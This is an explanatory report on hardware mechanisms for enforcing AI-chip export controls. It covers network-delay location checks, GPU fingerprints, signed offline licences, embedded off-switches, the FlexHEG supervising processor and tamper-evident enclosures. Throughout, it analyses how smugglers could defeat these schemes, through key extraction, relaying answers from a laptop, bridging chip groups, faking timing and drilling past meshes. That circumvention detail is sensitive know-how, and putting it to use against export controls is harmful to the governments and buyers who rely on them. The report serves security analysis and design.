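Public accounts of the H100 prototypes don't include how accurately the prototypes located the chip. CAIS Action Fund gives a figure of about 50 miles (80 km) but doesn't attribute it to a test of them. Tao Burga, who wrote the rebuilding.tech proposal, expects an accuracy of tens to hundreds of miles, while CSET puts it at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

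Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence uses the same principle. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* describes software that measures the delay to Nvidia's servers, with an accuracy "comparable to other internet-based services". That description is too vague to show whether the software could tell which of two neighbouring countries a chip is in. IANS reports in *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) that Nvidia now plans to require some cloud providers outside the United States to use the tool, which makes the question more urgent.

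Ordinary network measurements give a better idea of what to expect. *D-GATE* (2023) measured delays from a data centre in Paris to three others:

| Other end | Actual distance | Round trip | Bound at fibre speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring data centre in Paris | Very short | 0.668 ms | 67 km |
| Madrid | 1,052 km | 18.5 ms | 1,850 km |
| Northern Virginia | About 6,338 km | 76.6 ms | 7,660 km |

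The bounds are correct but loose. Over short distances, fixed equipment delays make up most of the measured time, so the test can only place a data centre next door within 67 km. The Madrid result shows why a distant landmark is of little use near a border.

Researchers have achieved much better precision by using many landmarks. IAPS cites a 2022 study that located machines in Europe to within about 100 km, using 80 landmarks chosen from a network of 3,500. *BFT-PoLoc* achieved similar precision across much of the United States with 450 landmarks. Both regions have dense, fast networks, so the results may not apply to South-East Asia.

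*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) reports the most detailed public results for data-centre GPUs. Alpay and Alpay rented GPUs and measured delays using RIPE Atlas, a public network of small measuring devices around the world. For an Nvidia B200, measurements from 168 devices placed the host within 44 km of the data centre the provider had named. The nearest device received a reply in 0.79 ms, so the host could be at most 79 km from it. For an older V100, whose nearest reliable landmark was farther away, the result was within 270 km. In both cases, the measurements ruled out all 11 false locations tested.

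The landmarks need checking too. A 169th device, listed as far from the B200, reported a delay impossibly short for that distance, almost certainly because its owner had registered the wrong location. Alpay and Alpay discarded it after comparing it with the others.

An earlier measurement of theirs was much less precise. They had a rented machine, apparently in Sofia, contact 48 landmarks. Thirty answered, and the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, which ruled out New York and Tokyo but not Reykjavik. A circle that size around Singapore would contain Shenzhen.

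An accuracy of 50 to 100 km would be enough to show that the fifth GPU isn't in China, but not that it is still in Singapore, because the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru is just across a narrow strait. Seoul and Gdansk, which are also close to restricted territory, would need more landmarks and better measurements than Singapore.

All these tests involved cooperative machines or simulated attacks. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a plan for a harder test, in which a government-funded institute would try to move GPUs undetected, fake their attestation and physically tamper with them. Lucid, which builds the system being tested, would not see the test plan in advance, and the results would be published even if they were bad.

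### The clock locates whatever has the key

The distance bound applies to the device that answered, which may not be the fifth GPU if the cloud company has copied the GPU's private key. A laptop in Singapore with that key could answer the landmark in 1 ms. This would show that a copy of the key is within 100 km of the landmark, but not where the GPU is.

Burga argues that this would be hard to do on a large scale, since a smuggler might have to extract a key from every GPU and then forge precisely timed answers for thousands of them. Extracting the keys may be hard, but the smuggler wouldn't have to forge the timing, because the laptop really is in Singapore. One laptop could answer for all eight GPUs, or for eight thousand, and more landmarks would only confirm its position more precisely. The scheme's security therefore depends on how hard it is to extract each key from its GPU.

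### Recognising the GPU by its physical traits

The method that Tee and Happel tested avoids this dependence on the key by using a *hardware fingerprint*, a set of measured physical or timing traits that differ slightly from chip to chip.

Their program makes the GPU's processing blocks race to update a shared counter. An H200 has 132 of these blocks, which can work at the same time. In each round, one thread (a single sequence of instructions) in every block waits for a short, pseudo-random time, adds one to the counter, and records the number it found there. The order in which the blocks reach the counter depends partly on tiny manufacturing differences, so after many rounds the recorded numbers form a pattern characteristic of that GPU.

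A single pattern would be easy to record and replay. The program therefore starts from a *seed*, a number that decides which threads take part and how long they wait. Each seed produces a different pattern. Before selling the GPU, the manufacturer would run the program with many seeds and store the results. A landmark could later send one of those seeds, time the answer and compare it with the stored pattern.

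The verifier can use each seed only once, so one check a week for five years would take about 260 seeds per GPU. If the factory ran each seed eight times, as Tee and Happel did for their reference set, this would take about 1.7 hours per GPU. The stored patterns would also have to stay secret, because a smuggler who obtained them could answer the checks from a laptop.

Tee and Happel ran the program ten times on each of their 24 H200s with each of two seeds, for 480 runs. For every GPU and seed, they treated eight runs as the factory's records and the other two as later checks. They matched each check to the stored pattern with the smallest total difference between corresponding numbers. This gave the 98.8% success rate for single checks and 100% for the better of two. With so few GPUs, the 95% confidence interval for the second figure extends down to 98.5%, so one error in every 67 checks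 would still be consistent with the data.

Finding the right GPU among 24 is also much easier than finding it among hundreds of thousands. An export authority would have to decide whether an answer came from the GPU in question or from an imitation, and the test included no imitations. Tee and Happel say that attackers must not be able to simulate the GPU or quickly calculate its pattern without having the chip, and that showing this would take repeated attempts to break the method. The stability of the patterns is also unproven, and if years of use change them, an honest owner could fail the check.

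The program's long running time may be a bigger obstacle. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, and the extra journey to Shenzhen adds about 26 ms, less than 1% of that. A smuggler could hide this delay by making the GPU run 1% faster. Tee and Happel recognise that an owner might speed up the program this way, but they don't report how much its running time varies. The program would provide useful evidence of location only if it took far less time to run, or if its running time were very hard to reduce.

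### Topology certificates

Alpay and Alpay use a related method for people who rent GPUs, who may want to know whether a GPU is the promised model in the promised place, and whether the provider has quietly replaced it. Their program needs no special access and no key from Nvidia. It maps how long each processing block takes to read from different parts of the GPU's memory. A *topology certificate* combines the network measurements with hashes of the program, its settings and a summary of this map, so that any later change can be detected.

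The map reveals the type of GPU well. On a B200, which is two joined pieces of silicon, the 148 blocks divide into two groups of 74, and reading across the join takes 30 clock cycles longer. The blocks on an H200 divide into two groups of 66, and those on a V100 don't divide. A provider that charged for a B200 but supplied a V100 would therefore have trouble hiding the substitution.

The evidence that the map identifies an individual GPU is weaker. The map stayed almost unchanged during six hours of heavy work on an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card. A simple classifier distinguished that card from an RTX PRO 6000 every time, but the two are different models. Alpay and Alpay didn't test whether the map can distinguish two cards of the same model, and they cite earlier research for that. A smuggler would have plenty of GPUs of the same model, so Tee and Happel's test on 24 H200s is more relevant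 to export controls.

Alpay and Alpay argue that the map also prevents relaying, since a stand-in computer could not reproduce the delays inside the registered GPU. Their tests don't establish this, because the RIPE Atlas devices timed a connection to an open port on the host, separately from the GPU's program. A dishonest provider could have a computer in Singapore answer the network measurements while a GPU in Shenzhen runs the program. The certificate would then pair a genuine map of the GPU in Shenzhen with the location of the computer in Singapore. To prevent this, the verifier would have to time the GPU's own answer, but a full map of the B200 takes about 2.5 seconds.

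## What must the hardware withstand when a chip limits its own use?

A usage control needs stronger hardware than a location report does, because a chip's owner can defeat the control without anyone outside the building noticing. A missing location report is at least a warning.

A smuggler also gains more by breaking a lock than by copying a key. A copied key only helps to hide a GPU's move to Shenzhen, where it can train models anyway. A locked GPU is nearly worthless there, and unlocking it restores its full value. In his proposal for rebuilding.tech, Burga suggests protection that takes significant time or money to remove from each chip. Protection with a firmware flaw that one program could exploit on every chip would not meet that standard.

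Researchers disagree about how secure these chips must be. CNAS (2024) proposed mechanisms inside chips that could prevent or limit unauthorised use, and cited the iPhone's security processor, which has largely withstood attacks. In a blog post about that report, struct (2024) objects that anyone evading export controls would invest far more than someone unlocking a phone, and would find and use any flaw, so the security must be nearly perfect. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes chips that need periodic authorisation, and aims to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, which doesn't require perfect security. That goal is reasonable if each chip takes separate work to unlock, but if one flaw unlocks them all, the security must be nearly perfect, as struct argues.

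### Offline licences

The owner of a smuggled GPU controls its network and can block a regulator's order to stop. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* concludes that a remote off-switch is reliable only if the chip stops whenever it lacks recent permission. With offline licensing, the permission is a small signed file that allows one chip to do a fixed amount of work. The owner can receive the file by email and copy it to the server, so the GPU needs no internet connection.

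Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a simple version that would need only new firmware. It measures work in clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's circuits, and the example licence allows 10^15 of them. At 1.7 billion cycles per second, that lasts about 6.8 days. If the fifth GPU has already used 41 licences, the next one would work like this:

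1. The regulator signs a file that contains the GPU's device ID, the licence number 42 and an allowance of 10^15 cycles.
2. The GPU checks that the device ID is its own, that 42 is higher than the last number it recorded, and that the allowance is plausible. It checks the signature with the regulator's public key, which is stored in its firmware.
3. It permanently records the number 42 and adds 10^15 cycles to its allowance.
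4. It subtracts cycles as it works. After 6.8 days the allowance reaches zero, and the GPU stops until it finds licence 43.

The cloud company can't use licence 42 twice, because each new licence must have a higher number than the last. It can't use the licence on the fourth GPU, which has a different device ID. The signature would no longer match if the company changed 10^15 to 10^18 to get almost 19 years of use.

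If the regulator discovers that the server has left Singapore, it can stop issuing licences, and the GPUs will stop within a week unless the company has stockpiled licences. To prevent this, Petrie suggests that the regulator issue new licences only after receiving attested proof that the chip has used its old ones.

### What must stay secret and what need only stay unaltered

The licence check itself doesn't depend on any secret inside the GPU. Only the regulator's private key can sign a licence, and that key never leaves the regulator. A laboratory that read every bit in the GPU would find a public key, a device ID and a licence number, all of which the regulator could safely publish. This is an advantage over a location control, where anyone who reads out the GPU's private key can impersonate the GPU from a laptop.

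The hardware must stop attackers from changing the licensing values stored on the chip. An attacker who replaced the regulator's public key with their own could sign an unlimited number of licences. Setting the recorded licence number back from 42 to 41 would make licence 42 valid again, and giving a thousand GPUs the same device ID would let them all run on one licence. An attacker could also tamper with the meter that counts cycles or the circuit that stops the chip.

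Petrie's design relies on secure boot to protect the public key. The key is part of the firmware, so changing it invalidates the manufacturer's signature. The chip must also refuse older firmware that lacks the licence check, so it stores the lowest permitted version number in protected memory. If the manufacturer signs a flawed version, owners can exploit the flaw indefinitely by never installing the fix. Deliberately inducing faults in the chip might also defeat secure boot. Petrie accepts that physical attacks can succeed but expects them to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

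The chip has to record used licences in memory that its owner can't rewrite, such as fuses. Nvidia's documentation implies that the H100 has such memory, but Petrie doesn't know how much is free and guesses tens or hundreds of bits. If each licence used up one of 100 fuses, the fuses would last 680 days. Larger licences would make them last longer, but would also let a smuggled GPU run for longer.

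A chip without suitable memory could generate a random number at each start and accept only a licence that contains it. This reverses the roles in attestation because the chip issues the challenge and the regulator has to answer it.

Licensing can also stop an honest customer's GPU. In Petrie's version, a GPU loses its unused allowance whenever the power goes off. A GPU that restarted every five days would use up 100 fuses in 500 days, even if the regulator approved every request. Petrie suggests storing several licences on the chip and automating most of the paperwork, which would prevent many interruptions but not the loss of fuses. O'Gara and colleagues also describe chips that slow down without a licence instead of stopping. This would reduce the harm to an honest customer whose licence is late, but it would also leave a smuggler with a partly useful chip.

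### Limits on which chips may be linked

Training a leading model takes thousands of chips that exchange data at high speed. A usage control could therefore leave each chip running but restrict which other chips it can work with. O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways to do this. In a *fixed set*, chips exchange data at high speed only within their group and have only a slow connection to everything else. With an *adjustable cap*, chips check one another's cryptographic identities and connect only up to a maximum number, which a regulator can change.

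If the eight GPUs in Singapore were a fixed set, the cloud company could still rent them out or train small models on them. A smuggler could do the same in Shenzhen, but would have trouble joining a hundred such servers into one large cluster.

Encryption could enforce either limit. In a protocol that Petrie and Aarne propose, each device creates a temporary key to encrypt its outgoing data and sends that key only to approved partners, encrypted with their public keys. Other chips would receive data they couldn't decrypt. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's direct links to other GPUs would take the equivalent of about 3% of the chip's computing capacity. Dedicated circuits could do the encryption instead, and the H100 already has some for its connection to the CPU.

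Unlike a licence check, this method relies on secrets inside the chip, namely the private key and the temporary keys. The list of partners or the cap only has to stay unaltered. A single opened GPU can also do more damage than it could under a licence check. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could act as bridges between groups that are supposed to be separate. Each group would train on its own share of the data, and the bridges would pass averaged corrections to the model between groups. To join 125 servers of eight GPUs each, a smuggler might have to open only one GPU per server, or 125 instead of 1,000.

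Data could also travel through the CPU instead, though more slowly. New training methods that need less communication would weaken the limit further without any tampering.

Repairs also complicate the design. If one of the eight GPUs burns out, the other seven must accept its replacement without accepting a smuggler's extra chip. O'Gara and colleagues list secure replacement as an open question.

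### Thousands of locks on one chip

If a chip checks its licence in only one place, an attacker has to defeat only that check. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip. Each block would disable a function the chip needs for ordinary work, such as adding numbers or routing data, unless its use was authorised.

Each block's allowance starts at zero when the power comes on. The block generates a random 128-bit nonce, which the owner sends to the authorising body. The body returns a signed licence for that nonce, and the block checks the signature and increases its allowance. It subtracts one for each operation it permits and stops when the allowance reaches zero. An old licence doesn't work because it was signed for an earlier nonce.

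In the main version, each block stores only a public key, which the factory builds into the wiring. There is again no secret to extract, and software can't change the key, so an attacker has to alter the circuits themselves, perhaps with a focused ion beam. Petrie would place the security circuits right beside the ones they control so that a mistake ruins the chip. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, only 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

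If a laboratory can disable one block without damaging the chip 99% of the time, and each attempt is independent, its chance of disabling 1,000 blocks on the same chip is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. Petrie mainly wants to stop a secret $1 billion project from unlocking 10,000 or more chips, and treats an attack by a state as a more ambitious case. For 10,000 chips, that budget is $100,000 per chip, far more than a smuggler could recover by reselling them.

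This calculation assumes that the attacker must defeat the blocks one at a time, but identical blocks share the same design flaws. For example, if a voltage change could make every random number generator repeat an old nonce, one old set of licences might unlock the whole chip repeatedly.

Petrie proposes mixing several kinds of block, including some with different cryptography and some with none. But some of these blocks store secrets that an attacker could try to extract. The kind without cryptography holds 10,000 secret bits and reveals up to 50 of them in each licence. After 100 licences, an attacker who had kept them all could guess a valid one in about a year at one guess per second.

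The design also makes the authorising body's private key a very valuable target outside the chip. A thief could use it to unlock every chip that depends on it, and destroying all copies would permanently disable those chips, because the matching public key is part of their wiring and can't be replaced. Petrie suggests requiring several bodies to sign, using different keys for different batches of chips, and keeping encrypted backups in several places. Requiring several signatures makes theft much harder, but an honest customer then depends on enough of those bodies being available.

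A network failure could stop honest customers' chips too, so Petrie proposes licences that last for days and can be delivered in an emergency by satellite or on a physical storage device. A fault in the security blocks would be harder to fix, because an update can't correct a circuit. Petrie expects chip makers' usual methods for checking circuits to keep this risk low.

### FlexHEG's supervising processor

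The designs above enforce fairly simple conditions, whereas FlexHEG would add a small supervising processor, the *guarantee processor*, to check the AI chip's work against rules that can change. In the version Petrie and Aarne consider most robust, everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through an *interlock*, a component that lets the guarantee processor inspect the data and block it.

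Using separate chips to run a workload and to police it has a security benefit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers security problems uniquely severe when one chip does both, and quotes an expert on how difficult it is to persuade hardware companies to put security ahead of performance. A small supervising processor can be simpler than a GPU, and its makers can publish its design without revealing the GPU's. But an attacker who rewired the hardware to bypass this processor could use the AI chip unsupervised, so flexHEG seals both inside one protective housing.

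One possible rule would limit the total number of operations that go into a model. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip kept only a running total, B's would be 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own work twice. In Petrie and Aarne's design, each interlock instead keeps a separate entry for every chip, so A's log shows 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B.

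A developer could try to hide earlier work by saving a half-trained model and loading it again as if it were new data. The interlock could refuse large amounts of outside data unless an auditor had approved it or first seen it several months before. A run ten times over the limit would then take more than two years.

To change the rules, a set number of authorised parties, say three out of five governments, would have to sign an update. An owner could choose not to install it, so the device would also need regular licences that specify a minimum version. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* gives the example of requiring a device to update every three months or stop working.

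The four designs have different things to protect inside the chip or its housing:

| Design | Must stay secret | Need only stay unaltered | Must resist physical interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licence | Nothing, unless the chip also signs reports | Regulator's public key, device ID and record of used licences | Secure boot, the meter and the circuit that stops the chip |
| Limits on linked chips | Private key and temporary keys | List of partners or cap | Key storage and the circuits that control the links |
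| Embedded off-switch | Nothing in the main version | Public key and allowance in each block | The blocks and the circuits they control |
| FlexHEG | Signing key and temporary keys | Rules, clock, logs and the rule-makers' public keys | The supervising processor and its connection to the AI chip |

The original flexHEG memo, which the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio (2024) published on his website, required that even highly sophisticated tampering could not bypass the check without permanently disabling the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* moves away from the idea of enforcing all the rules through the chips alone, without inspections or knowledge of where they are. That would require almost flawless software and physical protection, so early versions would probably still need inspections and a register of owners.

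### Why foreign buyers might refuse

The cloud company in Singapore would be paying $200,000 for GPUs that a foreign government could stop. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, asks whether even the milder measures in the Chip Security Act would preserve global trust in American technology. Buyers might also worry that the conditions will change later. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes using offline licences and fixed sets to stop very large training runs worldwide, which goes far beyond preventing smuggling.

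The flexHEG papers suggest several safeguards. Every rule could require approval from several major states, so that no single government could use the chips for its own political ends. A permanent set of basic permissions could keep some uses available even if a licence expired, though nobody could reliably close a loophole in it later. Owners could also use flexHEG only to prove what their chips had done, without letting anyone else stop the chips.

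These safeguards would make the chips easier to trust but less useful for American export controls. If several states had to approve every rule, the United States could not cut off a smuggler on its own. If the chips only supplied proof and did not restrict use, those smuggled to Shenzhen would keep running.

CNAS and Burga offer buyers a more practical benefit, easier access to chips. CNAS argues that controls inside chips could reduce the need for broad export restrictions. Burga would let companies in some restricted countries import more chips without a licence if the chips had approved security features. He would still exclude China and Russia because a determined state might defeat the protection. A company that can't otherwise get enough H100s might accept locked ones, but they would offer no benefit to a company that can already buy unlocked H100s.

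### What exists so far

Through Intel On Demand, Intel already sells some processors with functions that stay locked until the customer buys a licence. O'Gara and colleagues cite it as a precedent. It shows that chip licensing can work commercially, but Intel's customers have less to gain from breaking the lock than a smuggler would.

Offline licensing for AI chips has been proposed but not built. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a firmware proof of concept would take about three months and a sturdier version six, but didn't build one. In April 2026, Ansari still classed hardware-enforced licensing as needing research and development. The embedded off-switch also remains an unbuilt design. Limits on linked chips would use standard encryption, but O'Gara and colleagues leave open which component should enforce the limit.

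FlexHEG has a partial prototype that measures an AI chip's power consumption in fine detail. These measurements could help reveal what kind of work the chip is doing, but they can't stop that work on their own. Petrie and Aarne think a modified network card could provide an interlock for existing servers, and that a version added to existing hardware might be ready in two to four years if integration went smoothly. They estimate that if manufacturers built flexHEG into new chips instead, those chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of work to displace older ones in leading AI development.

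Of the locks that could stop a chip completely, the firmware licence is the quickest to deploy on GPUs already sold, but their owners would have to install it. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. That might persuade the cloud company in Singapore to install it, but not a smuggler whose GPUs are already in Shenzhen.

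## Can an AI chip be sealed in a protective enclosure?

A *secure enclosure* is a housing around a chip or board that resists, records or reacts to attempts to open it. Companies have sold small security processors in such enclosures for decades. These designs don't suit a data-centre GPU, because large amounts of heat, electricity and data have to pass through the enclosure's wall and technicians need to replace failed parts.

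### Resin, mesh and sensors

*Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues) describes two commercial modules that hold cryptographic keys for servers, one from IBM and one from HP. IBM's module is encased in hard, opaque resin, known as *potting*, which is difficult to drill through or dissolve. Under the resin, a flexible plastic envelope wraps around the circuit board. Fine conductive tracks zigzag across four layers of the envelope and leave no visible gaps. A circuit continuously measures the tracks' electrical resistance, so a drill that breaks one triggers an alarm. The track layout varies between modules, which makes it harder to practise on one and then open another.

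Other sensors can detect attacks that the mesh might miss. A light sensor inside the dark enclosure can detect a hole. Voltage sensors can detect an attempt to induce faults, and temperature sensors can detect an attempt to freeze the memory so that it keeps its contents without power. The module stores the keys in memory that needs constant power, and an alarm makes it erase them immediately. When the server is off, a battery powers both the memory and the monitoring circuit.

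The smallest hole that a mesh is sure to detect depends on the width of its tracks and the gaps between them. If both are 0.1 mm wide, any hole 0.3 mm across must sever a track. Smaller holes are of limited use to an attacker because a drill's working length is only about 15 times its diameter, so a 0.3 mm drill reaches 4.5 mm at most. The mesh in HP's module is much coarser, with 1 mm tracks and gaps. By the same reasoning, a hole of almost 3 mm might leave every track connected, yet one version of the module earned the highest FIPS 140-2 rating.

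### Batteries and transport

*The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures* (Obermaier and Immler, 2018) reviews battery-powered enclosures and recommends moving away from them. The battery adds weight, rules out long storage and complicates shipping. It also limits how carefully the circuit can check the mesh, because a measurement precise enough to expose a careful attacker needs more current than a crude check for broken tracks. A 1,200 milliamp-hour battery could supply a circuit that draws 0.02 milliamps for almost seven years, but one that draws 1 milliamp for only 50 days.

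The factory has to switch on the monitoring before the module leaves. Heat, cold and vibration on the journey make false alarms more likely, so these modules usually travel by priority shipping in insulated boxes with gel packs, according to Immler and colleagues. A GPU that passes through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller would need similar care for months.

Temperature is a problem in the data centre too. IBM specifies its module for use between 10 and 35°C. In Nvidia's newest AI racks, the coolant is at 45°C when it reaches the processors, according to Business Today (2026). An enclosure for these racks would have to tolerate that heat without treating it as tampering, and still detect an attacker deliberately heating or cooling the chip.

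### A wall that supplies the key

Immler and colleagues built a cover that needs no battery. It applies the principle of a physically unclonable function (PUF) to the enclosure wall instead of memory cells. The cover is a flexible circuit board, 14 cm square and about a quarter of a millimetre thick. Inside it, 16 electrodes cross 16 others, forming 256 sensing regions. Each region's *capacitance*, the amount of electric charge it stores at a given voltage, differs slightly from cover to cover because of tiny manufacturing differences.

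When the power comes on, the system works like this:

1. A circuit under the cover checks the electrodes for breaks and short circuits.
2. It measures the capacitances and uses stored correction data to remove small errors.
3. It derives a key from the result and uses the key to decrypt the protected system's firmware and secrets.
4. While the system runs, the circuit keeps checking the cover. If it detects damage, the system erases the decrypted secrets.

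If someone drills through the cover while the power is off, the capacitances change and the third step produces the wrong key. This works without a battery or alarm, so a GPU protected this way could spend a year in a warehouse and still start normally.

The cover is also harder to bypass than a mesh that measures resistance. An attacker can measure the resistance of a track in such a mesh and substitute a matching resistor, but the capacitances in the cover are so small that added wires would disturb them.

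Immler and colleagues made 115 covers and tested them with physical attacks and under different environmental conditions. They aimed for protection comparable to Level 3, not absolute security. They tested holes of at least 0.3 mm because they thought removing the cover without severely damaging it was impractical.

The correction data creates a trade-off, which *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) calls a "dilemma". The key has to survive ordinary changes in the environment but not an attack. If the system can correct larger errors, an honest owner is less likely to lose the key on a hot day, but an attacker can do more damage to the enclosure without changing the key.

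### Monitoring a whole server by radio

It is hard to wrap a fine mesh around something as large as a server, and nobody can reseal the mesh after opening it. Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (*Anti-Tamper Radio*, 2021) tried radio waves instead. Their system sends a signal between two antennas inside a metal case. The waves reflect off everything in the case, so a new object changes the received signal.

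In an empty box, the system detected needles 0.1 mm thick once they were 16 mm inside. Detection was harder in a running server, because fans and temperature changes also affect the signal. Over ten days of testing there, the system reliably detected needles 1 mm thick inserted 40 mm deep.

After a repair, a technician can close the server and record a new reference signal. This is very useful in a data centre, but someone trustworthy has to be there, or the owner could tamper with the server and then record a new reference. The system also needs a battery, and it has to treat any complete loss of power as possible tampering.

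*Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of the method in a working desktop computer. The researchers inserted a 0.3 mm needle 20 mm deep at 250 positions. With a signal 7 GHz wide, the system detected the needle every time, but a signal that wide may conflict with radio regulations. With only 20 MHz, it missed 77% of the insertions at one frequency. The researchers then tried 50 random settings of a small panel of 64 switchable reflectors in the case, and the system missed 36% to 70% of the insertions at that frequency, depending on the setting. The panel can also make the signal unpredictable, so an attacker who has studied an identical computer can't easily imitate it.

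These results don't show how often false alarms would occur. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues set the alarm threshold at the largest variation they had measured without a needle, so the test could not have produced a false alarm. Even ten days without one would only show, with 95% confidence, that false alarms occur no more than once every 3.3 days on average. If an operator with 4,000 servers would accept one false alarm a year, each server would have to average 4,000 years between false alarms. Showing this with the same confidence would take about 12,000 server-years without a false alarm, or three years of running all 4,000 servers.

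### What has to pass through the wall

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists cooling and fast links between chips as unsolved problems for enclosures, because heat and data have to pass through the enclosure. These flows have become large in systems such as Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, which Nvidia describes as a rack with 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 CPUs. Each of its 18 removable compute trays holds four GPUs.

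| What crosses the wall | Amount per GPU | What the opening costs in security |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | About 2,300 W (unofficial) | A gap for air or coolant can also admit a probe |
| Data to and from the rack's other GPUs | 3.6 terabytes per second | The mesh needs gaps for connectors, and the owner can reach the wires |
| Data to and from other racks | 0.2 terabytes per second | The same, with fewer wires |
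| Electricity | About 43 amps at 54 volts | The owner can measure power consumption or disturb the voltage |

The network figures come from the IT supplier WWT, and the rack's 54-volt supply from Gigabyte's *AI DLC Rack NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*. The heat figure of 2,300 W is less certain. It comes from the cloud provider CUDO Compute's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*, but another provider, Spheron, warns that Nvidia has not published it. The server maker 2CRSi estimates in *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell* that a full rack uses about 190 to 230 kW or more. That is 2,600 to 3,200 W per GPU, including its share of the CPUs and other parts, so 2,300 W is plausible.

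#### Heat

The wall can go between the chip and the metal plate that cools it, or it can surround both, as Petrie and Aarne explain. In the first position it has to be very thin and conduct heat very well. A rough calculation shows why an ordinary mesh wouldn't work. The temperature difference across a layer is

Δ*T* = *Pt*/(*kA*)

where *P* is the heat flow, *t* the thickness, *k* the material's thermal conductivity and *A* the area. Immler and colleagues' cover contains about 0.13 mm of plastic and adhesive, with a typical conductivity of about 0.2 watts per metre per degree. A Rubin GPU's two main pieces of silicon have a combined area of roughly 16 cm². Forcing 2,300 W through the plastic over that area would require a temperature difference of around 900°C. Spreading the heat over ten times the area would still leave about 90°C, which is far too much.

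If the wall surrounds the cooling plate instead, the coolant has to pass through the wall. It warms by about 10°C inside, so removing 9,200 W from the four GPUs in one tray takes about 14 litres a minute. A pipe that can carry this much is wide enough for an attacker's probe. Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping a closed loop of coolant inside the enclosure and passing its heat to a second loop at the wall. For air-cooled servers, they suggest metal-coated foam that lets air through but blocks any straight path. Radio sensing could detect a change in the foam's shape.

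Newer servers may be easier to enclose than older ones. Nvidia's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* describes cooling loops with a single inlet and outlet, and Rubin servers with sealed front panels instead of the perforated ones on air-cooled servers. The trays also have no fans, which removes one source of disturbance for radio sensing.

#### Data and power

Encryption largely protects data that leaves the enclosure. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin rack encrypts its links between GPUs and CPUs, so someone who taps a wire outside the enclosure gets only encrypted data. But the connectors still interrupt the mesh, and the designer has to stop an attacker from drilling beside them.

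The power supply is harder to protect because the owner provides it and can use it for power analysis or to induce faults. Filters and voltage sensors inside the enclosure make both attacks harder.

The location of the voltage converters also matters because it determines how much current must cross the enclosure wall. The silicon runs at roughly 1 volt, so supplying 2,300 W through a wall around only the chip package would require about 2,300 amps. If the enclosure also contains the circuits that convert 54 volts to 1 volt, only about 43 amps have to cross.

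### Repair and spare GPUs

Nvidia designed the rack's trays to be modular so that technicians can service them easily. A permanently sealed enclosure makes servicing harder, and this matters more as the number of parts inside grows. At the American supercomputing centre that Avellar cites, about 0.45% of GPUs needed replacing each year. At that rate, the chance that at least one of *n* GPUs fails within *y* years is 1 − 0.9955^(*ny*). Over five years, this is about 9% for a tray of four GPUs and 80% for a rack of 72. The chance that any part fails would be higher, because memory, CPUs, power converters and network cards also fail.

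Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare GPUs so that the system can keep working after a few failures. At the same failure rate, about 98% of racks would lose no more than four of their 72 GPUs in five years. If the customer paid for 68 working GPUs and treated the other four (about 6% of the total) as spares, a sealed rack might therefore last long enough, as long as nothing else inside needed repair. Spares work better where all the GPUs connect through central switches, as in Nvidia's racks, than in a grid like the one Google uses for its AI chips, where one failed chip can disrupt the routes between others.

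### From a piece of silicon to a whole rack

A smaller enclosure gives an attacker less for each success, but the manufacturer has to make more of them and fit them more closely around the hot parts. For one Vera Rubin rack, the choices look like this:

| What the wall surrounds | Units to seal | Main engineering problem | Effect on repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die (one piece of silicon) | 144, counting only the GPUs' main dies | Heat and all connections cross the protection, and memory stays outside | Little, since technicians don't repair dies |
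| Package (a GPU with its memory) | 72 | About 2,300 amps enter each package, and heat must leave through the wall or a cooling plate inside it | A failure costs one GPU |
| Board (two GPUs and a CPU) | 36 | Coolant and fast links cross the wall | A failure can cost two GPUs and a CPU |
| Tray, or server | 18 | 14.4 terabytes per second of links between GPUs cross the wall | A failure can take four GPUs out of service |
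| Rack | 1 | The wall is large, with more room for flaws | Almost every repair means opening it |

One advantage of enclosing the whole rack is that the GPUs' fastest links, which carry a total of about 260 terabytes per second, stay inside. Building a rack enclosure also requires less knowledge of the chip's design, so Petrie and Aarne expect large enclosures to be quicker to develop. But an attacker who opens a rack enclosure gets access to all 72 GPUs.

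The tray looks like the best compromise for tamper evidence. Technicians already remove it as a unit, its cooling loop needs only two openings, and a manufacturer could reseal it after a repair. A usage lock also needs some protection on the chip itself, because breaching one tray enclosure would give an attacker access to four GPUs. Petrie and Aarne favour combining the two. The outer enclosure would make it harder to bring a tool such as a focused ion beam close enough to attack the inner protection.

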